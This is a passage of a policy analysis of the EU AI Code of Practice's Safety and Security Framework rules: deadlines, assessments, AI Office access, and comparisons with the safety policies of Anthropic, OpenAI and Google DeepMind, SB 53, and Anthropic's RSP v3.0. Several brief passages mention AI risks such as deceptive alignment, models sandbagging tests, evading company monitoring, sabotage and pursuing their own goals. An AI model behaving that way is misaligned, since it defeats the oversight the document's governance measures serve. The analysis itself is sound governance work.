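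One late alert over a holiday probably does not materially undermine adherence to the Framework. But if the company checks its records and finds that 40 of the last 200 alerts waited longer than 24 hours, it has been breaking its Framework routinely. An assessment is then due, even if the jailbreak no longer works and the next annual assessment is months away.

The assessment of adequacy would have to cover whether the filters and the 24-hour rule are appropriate now and for the next 12 months. If the company expects its number of users to double by the end of the year, it has to consider whether its reviewers could handle twice as many alerts. The assessment of adherence would list all 40 late reviews and any other breaches since the last assessment, and explain why they happened, perhaps because two night-shift posts were unfilled. The remediation plan might be to fill the posts by June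 and, until then, to automatically suspend any account whose alert nobody has reviewed within a day.

An assessment does not have to lead to a new version of the Framework if it finds that the text is still accurate, adequate and state of the art. If the company fills the posts and meets its 24-hour promise, it has corrected its conduct and does not need to change the text. If it makes automatic suspension permanent, it should probably add this to the Framework's description of safeguards.

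The company could also end the breaches by changing the promise to 72 hours. The Code does not forbid this outright, but the company would have to give its reasons in the changelog, and the new text would still have to be adequate and at least state of the art. That would be hard to argue after a case in which nine days nearly proved too long.

The near miss may also undermine the Model Report's case for accepting the model's risks. If so, the company has to repeat the full process for this model and update the report, whether or not it has to assess the Framework.

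### Who reviews the assessment, and who receives it

The Code requires outsiders to test most models but does not require anyone outside the company to review a Framework assessment. It also does not specify who inside the company should carry out the assessment, so the team that runs the safety tests could assess whether it had run them properly.

The assurance role under Commitment 8 provides a partial check, but it need only involve outsiders "as appropriate". At a small company, the board can provide the check by approving the assessment. A larger company could use the European Commission's checklist to help choose a reviewer.

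METR's example Framework goes further than the Code. Under it, the company's head of internal audit reports directly to the board and can examine both the Framework's adequacy and the company's compliance with it. Independent experts also answer questions at least quarterly, including whether the company's internal models are far more capable than its public ones and whether a small group of employees could take control of them. Staff can comment anonymously on the resulting report, which goes to the board and relevant government bodies. Quarterly outside reviews would be expensive, but they would reduce the problem of a company assessing its own conduct.

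The chairs dropped the third draft's rule on sending the assessment to the AI Office, so the Code does not require signatories to send it. The Code does not expressly require a written assessment either, but without a document a board could hardly approve the assessment and staff could hardly follow its remediation plans.

The AI Office can still ask to see a Framework assessment. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of their risk processes, measures and "key decisions" so that they can show on request that they have followed the Code, and these records almost certainly include Framework assessments. Separately, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documentation from any provider, whether or not it has signed the Code.

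Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access to documents is not enough, because providers do not have to disclose judgement calls, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. For signatories, the record of key decisions partly answers this objection. But each company decides which of its decisions are "key", and the AI Office has to know enough to request them. Unless it makes a request, the Office may see no sign of an assessment other than a changelog entry, and an assessment that leads to no update does not produce one.

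## When the AI Office and the public see the Framework

A signatory must give the AI Office its Framework within a fixed time, a requirement that doesn't apply to its Framework assessments. The timetable combines the AI Act's deadline for notifying the Commission of a new model with deadlines from the Code.

### From notification to access

Under *Article 52* of the AI Act (the European Commission's consolidated text), the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission applies to every provider, whether or not it has signed the Code. The two weeks can start before a model meets the condition for systemic risk, once it becomes known that the model will meet it. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk and may fine the provider.

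The remaining deadlines apply only to signatories. The Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) requires a signatory to confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever comes first. The signatory must then give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirmation. The same deadline applies to each confirmed update, even a small correction.

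The notification can come early. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) expects companies to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to plan and reserve computing capacity anyway. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the two-week notification period starts then. A first Framework can therefore be due six weeks after the estimate, when training may have barely begun. This partly restores the link to training that the Code lost when the chairs dropped the second draft's deadline.

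If the estimate is below the threshold, the company has to keep monitoring its compute use, because the model can still cross it later. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating non-public synthetic training data, even data the company later discards. The notification can be short, since it mainly has to give the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how the company arrived at it.

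A company can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to the guidelines, making this argument does not suspend its obligations, so a signatory that contests the classification still has to prepare its Framework on time.

The four weeks run from the actual notification, so a company that notifies late also gets a later date for its Framework. But late notification breaches the Act, and the limit of two weeks before launch does not move. The gap is larger when the Commission designates a model on its own initiative. The four weeks then never start, because the company sends no notification, and if the model is already on sale, the pre-launch limit has passed. The Code sets no separate deadline for this case.

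### A worked calendar

Suppose another company is developing its first systemic-risk model. It planned to use 9.0 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. On 1 March 2027 it decides to add a long round of fine-tuning, which will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. It now knows the model will cross the threshold, and it notifies the Commission on the last permitted day.

| | Launch on 30 April | Launch on 16 April |
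|---|---|---|
| Notification (AI Act) | 15 March | 15 March |
| Four weeks after notification | 12 April | 12 April |
| Two weeks before launch | 16 April | 2 April |
| Last day to confirm the Framework | 12 April | 2 April |
| Last day to give the AI Office access, if the company confirms on that day | 19 April | 9 April |
| Time left before launch | 11 days | 7 days |

For a launch on 26 April, both limits would fall on 12 April. The deadline would be earlier if the company launched sooner, but it would stay at 12 April for any later launch. If the company launched in December, the AI Office would have the Framework more than seven months before the launch.

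The Code's four-week deadline after notification is for confirming the Framework. The deadline for giving the AI Office access runs from that confirmation. A common summary of the Code confuses the two and has companies sending the Framework within four weeks of notification. With the 30 April launch, the company can confirm the Framework on 12 April and give access on 19 April, five weeks after notification. But if it confirmed the Framework on 17 March, it would have to give access by 24 March, and relying on the summary and waiting until 12 April would break the commitment.

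These deadlines matter less for a company that already has a confirmed Framework. It mainly has to make sure its Framework still covers the new model. The Code does not expressly state whether an update made for that purpose must also be confirmed two weeks before launch. If this is not required, a company could confirm a looser risk tier on Monday 12 April, release the model on Friday 16 April, and show the AI Office the change on Monday 19 April. That would defeat the purpose of the pre-launch deadline, so the stricter reading seems better, but the wording allows either.

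### Access without approval

Commitment 1 does not require the AI Office to approve or comment on a Framework, and the company does not have to wait for an answer before launching. A week is long enough for the Office to notice that a Framework has no tier for harmful manipulation, but probably too short to judge whether the tiers for cyber offence are set at the right levels. If the Office does not respond, the company cannot assume that its Framework is adequate.

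Informal contact may therefore matter more than the formal deadline. The guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" while companies are still training their models, which would let the Office raise problems before a company sets a launch date. The Office can also demand more information under the AI Act. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

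### Redactions and confidentiality

The rules on access are stricter for the Framework than for the Model Report.

| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI Office gets access | Within five business days of confirmation | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Possible extension | None | Up to 15 business days, if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report |
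| Permitted redactions | None | Those that national security laws require |

The drafters do not explain why only the Model Report has an exception for national security. The reason is probably that the Report contains test results and samples of the model's output, which could include classified information, such as details about nuclear weapons. A Framework is more general, but a company might still base its nuclear tier on classified tests run with a government laboratory. The Code cannot exempt the company from its country's secrecy laws, so the company would have to define the tier without the classified details.

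An unredacted Framework also contains only what the company chose to put in it. A company could write a short Framework and keep its exact thresholds in an internal manual, much as Anthropic kept its detailed list of worrying CBRN capabilities confidential. The duty to describe and justify the acceptance criteria limits how much a company can leave out, but GovAI concluded that existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they document biological risks and communicate them to the Office.

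The Commission is legally required to protect the Frameworks that signatories give it, even though the Code is voluntary. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. In particular, they must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as public and national security. The authorities must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete data they no longer need. A recital in the Code confirms that Article 78 covers information that signatories send under the Safety and Security chapter.

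Frameworks need good security because a full one could show a thief which protections for the model weights are in place and which are only planned. Companies have to submit them through EU SEND. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* say this platform ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of the documents.

Article 78 allows a Framework to be shared outside the AI Office in some circumstances. The Commission can still issue warnings and exchange information with national authorities. Where necessary, it can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it adequately confidential.

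The recital in the Code that refers to Article 78 should also make companies more willing to write frankly about the future. The AI Office is to treat information about future developments and business activities as subject to change, so a company that forecasts a dangerous capability for 2028 is not promising to build it by then.

### What the public gets

The public has a much weaker claim to see the Framework. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would make their safeguards less effective if published, as well as sensitive commercial information. A company could reasonably remove details of its misuse filters to protect its safeguards, and perhaps its timeline estimates because they hint at its product plans.

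The Code does not explain when publication is necessary, so each company makes the initial judgement. The AI Office's access to the full text is a fairly weak reason for withholding the tiers and main safeguards from the public. Independent researchers can't check whether a model has reached a tier if they haven't seen its definition, and a business that builds on the model may need to know which safeguards to leave in place. The Code relies on outside evaluators and on cooperation with such businesses.

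The Code requires a published summary of a Model Report to include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but it sets no minimum content or publication deadline for a summary of a Framework. A Framework summary may therefore contain little, even when one is required. The three leading companies had already gone beyond this requirement by publishing their voluntary frameworks.

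*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a similar division in the Act's rules for general-purpose models: sensitive information goes to narrower audiences in confidence. For example, the public receives a summary of a model's training content, while the authorities can get fuller documentation. The Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. People can see from that list which models the rules cover, but not how the companies manage the risks.

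Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind companies' safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive test. Companies would still be free to make their own choices. A taxonomy like this would make published summaries easier to compare, which the Code does little to ensure.

### Similarly safe or safer models

A signatory does not have to publish even a summary of its Framework if all its models are "similarly safe or safer models". Such a model poses no materially greater risk than an existing "safe reference model".

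A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025. This rule is generous, since the model need not have been assessed under the Code. A newer model qualifies if it has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report. In both cases, the signatory must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that a signatory knows enough about its own models.

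The company then compares its model with the reference, one systemic risk at a time. The model is similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm;
- the model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- the company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially.

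Suppose a company withdraws its strongest model, which it fully assessed in 2026, and then sells only a weaker one that it trained separately. If the weaker model meets the conditions for every risk, the company need not publish a summary of its Framework. It must still have a Framework and give the AI Office access to it. If new evidence later shows that the stronger model was not safe, the company has six months to find another reference model or apply the Code in full.

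Companies at the frontier can rarely use this exemption, because each new flagship model normally scores higher than the last. It mainly helps companies some way behind the frontier.

### Small companies and older models

A small company that signs the Code and trains a systemic-risk model has the same five business days as a large company such as Google. It is also not exempt from publishing a summary, although a recital in the Code allows for exempting small companies from some reporting commitments. Fewer small companies may face these requirements in future if the European Commission raises the compute threshold, which it describes as "currently under review".

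For models already in development when the obligations began on 2 August 2025, companies were expected under the guidelines to notify the Commission within two weeks, by 16 August. A signatory that notified the Commission on that day had to confirm its Framework by 13 September and give the AI Office access to it by 19 September.

The European Commission was lenient about such dates at first. In its questions and answers on the Code, it promised that signatories who did not carry out every commitment immediately would not count as having broken them. In its FAQ for signatories, it said only that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider the commitments broken. This leniency ended when enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

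The August 2027 deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 also applies to later versions from the same main training run. The Code requires signatories to confirm their Framework at least two weeks before launch, which is impossible for a signatory whose only models have already launched, and it sets no alternative deadline. Such a company would be wise to confirm its Framework by 2 August 2027, since it will rely on the Code to show compliance from that day.

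## What the voluntary frameworks already covered in July 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety policies when the Code was published on 10 July 2025. None of the three policies would have fully met Commitment 1, though no law required them to.

The table compares the Code's main requirements with version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's. "Yes" means the company already had roughly what the Code requires, and "part" means it had some of it. The numbers refer to sections of the Anthropic and OpenAI documents. For Google DeepMind, the entries name the threshold or procedure instead.

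| Demand | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger points for lighter-touch tests | Part: "routinely"; fixed triggers only for full tests (3.1) | Part: before each covered release (3.2, 3.3) | No: "regularly" |
| Tiers for CBRN | Yes (2, App. C) | Part: biological and chemical only (2.2, 2.3) | Yes: CBRN uplift level |
| Tiers for loss of control | Part: automated AI research only (2, App. C) | Part: AI self-improvement only (2.2, 2.3) | Yes: levels for deceptive alignment and AI research |
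| Tiers for cyber offence | No: under study (2) | Yes (2.2) | Yes: cyber uplift and autonomy levels |
| Tiers for harmful manipulation | No (2, note 2) | No (2.3) | No: not among its domains |
| Mitigations for each tier | Part: top level unfinished (2, 4) | Part: top level unfinished (2.2, App. C) | Part: higher deceptive-alignment level left open |
| Timeline forecasts | Part: informal, up to the next tests (3.2) | No | No |
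| Outside input into decisions | Part: expert feedback, sometimes beforehand (3.3, 7.2) | Part: optional expert opinions (5.2) | No: no process described |
| Allocation of responsibility | Part: no overall assurance role (7.1) | Part: no overall assurance role (App. B) | Part: councils approve response plans; one reviews implementation |
| Update process | Yes (7.1) | Yes (App. B) | Part: approver not stated |
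| Yearly assessment of adequacy | Part: approved safeguards only (4.3) | Yes (App. B) | Part: periodic review |
| Yearly assessment of adherence | Yes: third-party review (7.2) | Part: investigates staff reports (5.1) | Part: periodic review by a council |
| Changelog | Yes (7.1, changelog) | Yes (App. A) | Part: version, date and some reasons |
| Access for the regulator | Part: plan to share confidential CBRN list with safety institutes (App. C, note 20) | No | No |
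| Public summary | Yes: full text | Yes: full text | Yes: full text |

Of the 45 entries, 14 are "yes", 21 are "part" and 10 are "no". Some are debatable. Anthropic's two fixed triggers resembled the Code's trigger points, but they started the full assessment. The quick test before it, which corresponds to the Code's lighter-touch evaluation, had no schedule. OpenAI's CBRN entry could arguably be a "yes", because the Code does not require a tier for every kind of weapon and OpenAI explained why it left two kinds out.

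### Harmful manipulation and the other specified risks

Addressing harmful manipulation is the only requirement that none of the three companies met even in part. Anthropic thought the capability was too poorly understood to justify a commitment. OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". A model that gradually shifted the opinions of millions of people would probably fail at least two of these criteria, because the effect is slow and hard to measure.

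The Code requires a measurable tier even for a risk that a company had left out because nobody could measure it. This is new work for the company, which might choose a convenient test over a meaningful one. Still, even a poor test gives the AI Office something to question that it wouldn't have if the company left the risk out.

Henry Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers that no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four specified risks, and the table supports his claim. Google DeepMind had tiers for three. OpenAI fully covered one and partially covered two. However, four of the five capabilities it was still researching concern loss of control, such as undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests. Anthropic fully covered only CBRN.

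Anthropic's gap on cyber offence was probably the more serious in practice, because models were already becoming useful to hackers. Anthropic promised to test for cyber capabilities "either pre- or post-deployment", so it could have released a model before running those tests. The Code requires signatories to assess this risk before a model goes on the market.

### Timeline forecasts

None of the three policies gave a date or a probability for reaching the next threshold. OpenAI came closest when it wrote in its introduction of systems that "will soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm", but "soon" is too vague to check. OpenAI also used forecasts to decide whether to test a model during development, but did not include them in its policy.

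Anthropic included informal forecasts in every full assessment. Its staff would estimate how much widely available techniques for improving a model's performance would advance by the next round of testing, and how the model would then score on the same tests. The forecasts covered only the period up to that round, and did not include when a model would reach a new tier. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds served a similar purpose.

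Anthropic considered such forecasts an open research question. When it dropped its sixfold safety buffer in 2024, it said the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise figure. This is a fair objection to exact dates but a weaker one to the Code, which allows wide ranges and calls for companies to state their uncertainties. The companies presumably had rough estimates, because they plan computing capacity and security work well ahead, but there was no written version that an outsider could compare with events.

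### A record of adherence

Only Anthropic had a scheduled check on whether it was following its own policy. A third party would review its compliance each year, and Anthropic would conduct more frequent reviews itself. Anthropic noted that nobody had done this for such a policy before. The third-party review covered only procedure, so a safeguards report completed on time could pass even if the safeguards were weak.

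The Code requires a list of every breach since the last assessment, with reasons. Anthropic's yearly review would not necessarily have produced such a list, but the company also promised to investigate reported breaches, correct them and document the corrections. It also promised to update its board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. Together, these promises come close to meeting the Code's requirement.

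OpenAI relied on its employees to raise concerns, which it would then track and investigate. A missed test would go unrecorded if nobody noticed it or was willing to report it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council would "periodically review" how the company carried out its framework. These reviews could have been thorough, but the company set no interval for them and did not promise a written result.

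### Measurable tiers and overall risk

A "yes" for tiers does not always mean that a framework met the Code's further requirement that tiers be measurable. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds were mostly qualitative and not clearly linked to specific tests. The exceptions were their top thresholds for AI research, which both companies expressed partly in numbers.

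Anthropic's best tests changed so often that it did not want its board to approve each one in advance, so it instead required a written argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. OpenAI did set warning scores for its automated tests in advance, but it left the figures out of its framework, and its Safety Advisory Group could weigh them against other evidence. Flexible testing is useful when methods are improving quickly, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has quietly moved a threshold.

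The justifications were also thin. Anthropic admitted in a note that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN weapons. The whole field probably shared this uncertainty, since METR (2025) observed that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. The Code doesn't resolve this problem, but it requires signatories to explain their choice.

None of the three companies described how it would judge a model's risks together, as the Code requires. Anthropic and OpenAI tied their safeguards to individual thresholds, and Google DeepMind did the same with its safety cases. OpenAI did warn that a model combining strong hacking skills with the ability to act alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. It therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale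 internal use of a model with High cyber capability. That rule is sensible, but OpenAI had no general method for finding other dangerous combinations.

Measure 6.1 in the European Commission's text requires a signatory's Security Goal to cover insider threats, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had just removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must protect against. A signatory that kept this exclusion in its Framework would need a strong argument for it.

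### Where the companies promised more than the Code

All three companies published their policies in full, while the Code requires at most a summary. Anthropic also promised to release summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model, and to report periodically on possible breaches. The Code does not require signatories to publish their breaches.

Anthropic's third-party review also went beyond the Code, which lets a company assess its own adherence without an outsider. Nor does the Code require a signatory's Framework to set out some of the consequences that the companies had written down, such as Anthropic's promise to delete the weights of a model it could not secure and OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level.

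Anthropic and OpenAI had fairly detailed rules for their staff. Anthropic's employees could report breaches anonymously, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to members of the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's employees could request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Measure 8.3 lists internal reporting channels and protection from retaliation among its examples of a healthy risk culture, so signatories have some choice about how to provide one.

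A company that copied only the Code's minimum into its policy could therefore end up with a weaker document in some respects. The Code lets a signatory keep its stricter promises but does not require it to keep them in its Framework.

### The study by Stelling and colleagues

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the Code with industry practice. They took the safety and security measures from all sixteen commitments in the third draft and searched for relevant passages in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the three leading developers. These documents included safety frameworks and model cards (company reports on individual models). For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They separately list the measures for which they found fewer than three.

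A match shows that a company had publicly written something close to a measure, which is evidence against the complaint that the drafters invented demands no developer had considered. But five companies out of more than a dozen may be a minority. The five may also differ from one measure to the next, so the study could not show that any one company met most of the draft.

A relevant passage may also cover only part of a measure. One could reasonably quote Anthropic's sentence on informal forecasts beside a requirement for forecasts, although Anthropic forecast neither tiers nor dates. Such a passage does not show whether the company did what it had written, and Stelling and colleagues stated that their report was not an indication of legal compliance.

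A passage can also be relevant without obliging the company to do anything. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examined which actions OpenAI's text demands, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses, and reached the conclusion in its title. OpenAI wrote that it would not deploy a model with High capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. But its leadership decided what was sufficient and could accept any remaining risk, so in that sense the text guaranteed a decision by the leadership rather than a particular safeguard.

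The study's other main limit is that it used the third draft of the Code, which lacked the final version's check on adherence. It therefore cannot show how common such checks were. The adherence check is one of the demands on which the three companies differed most.

### The Future of Life Institute's tables

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an index of AI companies' safety practices that included four tables based on the Code. The tables cover risk identification, threshold setting, mitigation and monitoring, and governance. Each places a summary of the Code's measures beside what eight companies had written: the three leading developers, Meta, xAI, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute found no published safety framework from any of the three Chinese companies.

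These tables use the final Code and show how the companies differ. In the governance table, Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned audits only in connection with security. Neither therefore gets a "yes" for responsibility above, since the Code calls for someone to tell the board whether the company's risk processes as a whole are adequate.

The tables need some care as evidence about July 2025, though. The Anthropic and OpenAI columns use the versions in force when the Code appeared, but for Google DeepMind the institute mostly used version 3.0, which the company dates to 22 September 2025, more than ten weeks after the Code. That version added harmful manipulation, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that one of the three leading companies had covered this risk before the Code required it. A few entries, including the one on the AGI Safety Council, are marked as coming from version 2.0.

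The Future of Life Institute also mixed company policies with reports on later models. Its mitigation table describes the safeguards for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the Code. Those reports are evidence of what the companies did, but not of what their policies required.

Some summaries are also imprecise. In the governance table, decisions at Anthropic "escalate" to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which suggests that both had to agree. Under the policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer only had to share their decision with them. The summary of Measure 4.1 applies thresholds to every identified risk, but the Code allows other criteria for risks outside the four specified ones if tiers don't suit them.

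### Did the Code codify existing practice or extend it?

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote shortly after the Code's publication that the Safety and Security chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Its main reasons were that companies had almost never defined how much risk was acceptable, and that fewer than half of the firms in one review had reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

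The opposite view is that the chapter mostly codified what leading companies were already doing. Stelling and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view, though they do not argue for it. Even Papadatos, who considered the Code a major advance, described the Framework as similar to existing safety policies. Anthropic had hoped for something like this, and meant its own policy partly as a prototype that other companies could adopt and that might inform regulators.

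The two views are partly about different things. CSET was comparing the whole chapter, including outside testing and incident reporting, with practice across the whole industry. For a developer with no published safety framework, almost everything in Commitment 1 would have been new. The view that the Code codified existing practice is strongest for the Framework alone and for the companies whose policies had served as models for it.

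CSET's first reason is also less decisive than it seems. The three companies defined dangerous capabilities rather than acceptable amounts of harm, but the Code allows signatories to do the same, since tiers have to be based on capabilities. CSET thought setting these tiers in advance would stop companies from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release. But all three companies already set thresholds in advance, and a signatory can still revise its tiers if it explains the change and the new version is adequate.

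Five of the table's rows concern a company's internal organisation: responsibility, updates, the two yearly assessments and the changelog. None of the 15 entries in those rows is a "no", so the Code mostly made existing habits more regular. The ten "no" entries all concern which risks a company must cover, when it must test, what it must forecast, and how it deals with people outside the company. In those areas the Code extended practice even at the three companies that had done the most.

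If the 21 entries marked "part" count as precedents, they support the codification view, because 35 of the 45 entries then had some basis in what the companies had already written. But a partial basis does not fulfil a commitment. On 31 of the 45 entries, the company still had to add something before its policy could serve as a Framework. By that measure, CSET's description is more accurate, though "far beyond" overstates the gap for these three companies.

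## The companies' responses, August 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to the new legal requirements by writing a compliance framework for regulators, separate from its voluntary framework, which it can change on its own authority. Google DeepMind seems to have kept a single framework and added some of the Code's language to it.

### What SB 53 requires

The companies wrote the new documents because of both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic, which endorsed it, the law also covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection, exempts smaller companies, and leaves developers some freedom in how they carry out their safety measures.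 METR quotes the law as requiring a framework to address how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks, whereas a signatory of the Code has to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. Anthropic noted in its endorsement of SB 53 that companies must be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. A company that departs from its Framework under the Code has to record and explain the breach, and any fine would have to be based on the AI Act. Breaking a promise in an SB 53 framework therefore probably carries a more direct legal risk than breaking the same promise in an EU Framework, and certainly a greater risk than breaking it in a voluntary policy.

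SB 53 also seems to cover a narrower set of harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both laws, refers to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't include these figures, so they presumably come from SB 53. A campaign that gradually changed the opinions of millions of voters would not fit that description, but it could well count as harmful manipulation under the Code.

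### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to the launch announcement, the framework sets out capability tiers for cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, and explains how Anthropic mitigates these risks, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic described much of this as an evolution of what it already did. The cyber offence tiers were new, however, because version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had listed cyber operations only as a risk under study.

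The announcement did not mention harmful manipulation, but Anthropic included it in a description of the compliance framework dated 23 July 2026. The company may have added the risk after the announcement, or the announcement, which was mainly about SB 53, may have listed only the risks relevant to that law. By July the framework covered, at least in name, all four of the Code's specified systemic risks. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

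It is less clear whether this document is Anthropic's Framework under the Code. The launch announcement called it the company's compliance framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", without naming the EU. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) listed the Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as rules that require such frameworks, and said the company addressed them through public documentation "including" the Frontier Compliance Framework. That wording allows for a separate text that only the AI Office sees, and the timing also suggests there may be one. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 before December 2025, so under the Code's normal timetable it would probably have needed a confirmed Framework earlier. It may have given the AI Office an earlier document, or relied on the Commission's lenient approach in the first year.

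The Frontier Compliance Framework is most likely the public version of Anthropic's EU Framework, or overlaps with it heavily. But Anthropic has not stated the link as plainly as OpenAI has, so something missing from the public document may still be in the text for the AI Office.

Anthropic made the division between its two documents explicit in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would use separate documents to address regulatory requirements that "exceed or differ from" the policy. It wanted the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considered most important, such as existential threats, rather than cover every legal obligation. Anthropic kept this clause in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

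### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The earlier policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stronger safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic does not commit to adopting them on its own.

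| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3 (from February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Withhold or withdraw the model; pause training of models at least as capable | No commitment to pause |
| Risks with thresholds | CBRN weapons; automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
| Security for the top AI-research threshold | At least Anthropic's own level 4, to keep out state-backed thieves | Ambitious research projects on security; RAND level 4 recommended to the industry |
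| Future goals | Required safeguard levels, the higher ones largely undefined | Public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Assessment of overall risk | None required | Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all leading developers do, so a company that paused alone might not make anyone safer. If others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

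Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution, but this uncertainty made it difficult to persuade other companies or governments to act.

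The highest safeguards also posed a problem for Anthropic, which cited RAND's view that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It also saw little prospect of US federal regulation that would make all developers take the same precautions.

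Williams and Freund describe another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by GovAI. The old thresholds could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. Any policy under which a company judges its own models has this weakness. Removing the consequences of a threshold is one way to deal with it, but another would be to give the decision to someone outside the company.

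### The case against the change, and for it

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, because they thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, breaking that commitment would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have credibly warned the rest of the world. A report that admits to unacceptable risks but still justifies a release would have much less effect.

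They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would weaken their own without adding anything in return. The old policy's footnote on competitors made the promise less binding than Anthropic had let it appear, and some people had lost trust in the company as a result.

Their view became more positive when they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would then have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the footnote when the time came, but that would have given it a reason to play down the risk from its models. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and explain why. They also noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards and had promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable.

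This argument is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused anyway, as Williams and Freund thought likely. But the promise could still have had some value, because breaking it would have been embarrassing, which gave people inside the company an argument for delaying a release. The timing of the change also weakens Anthropic's case. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it was not avoiding the subject. But version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement just as it was becoming hard to show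 that the requirement did not apply.

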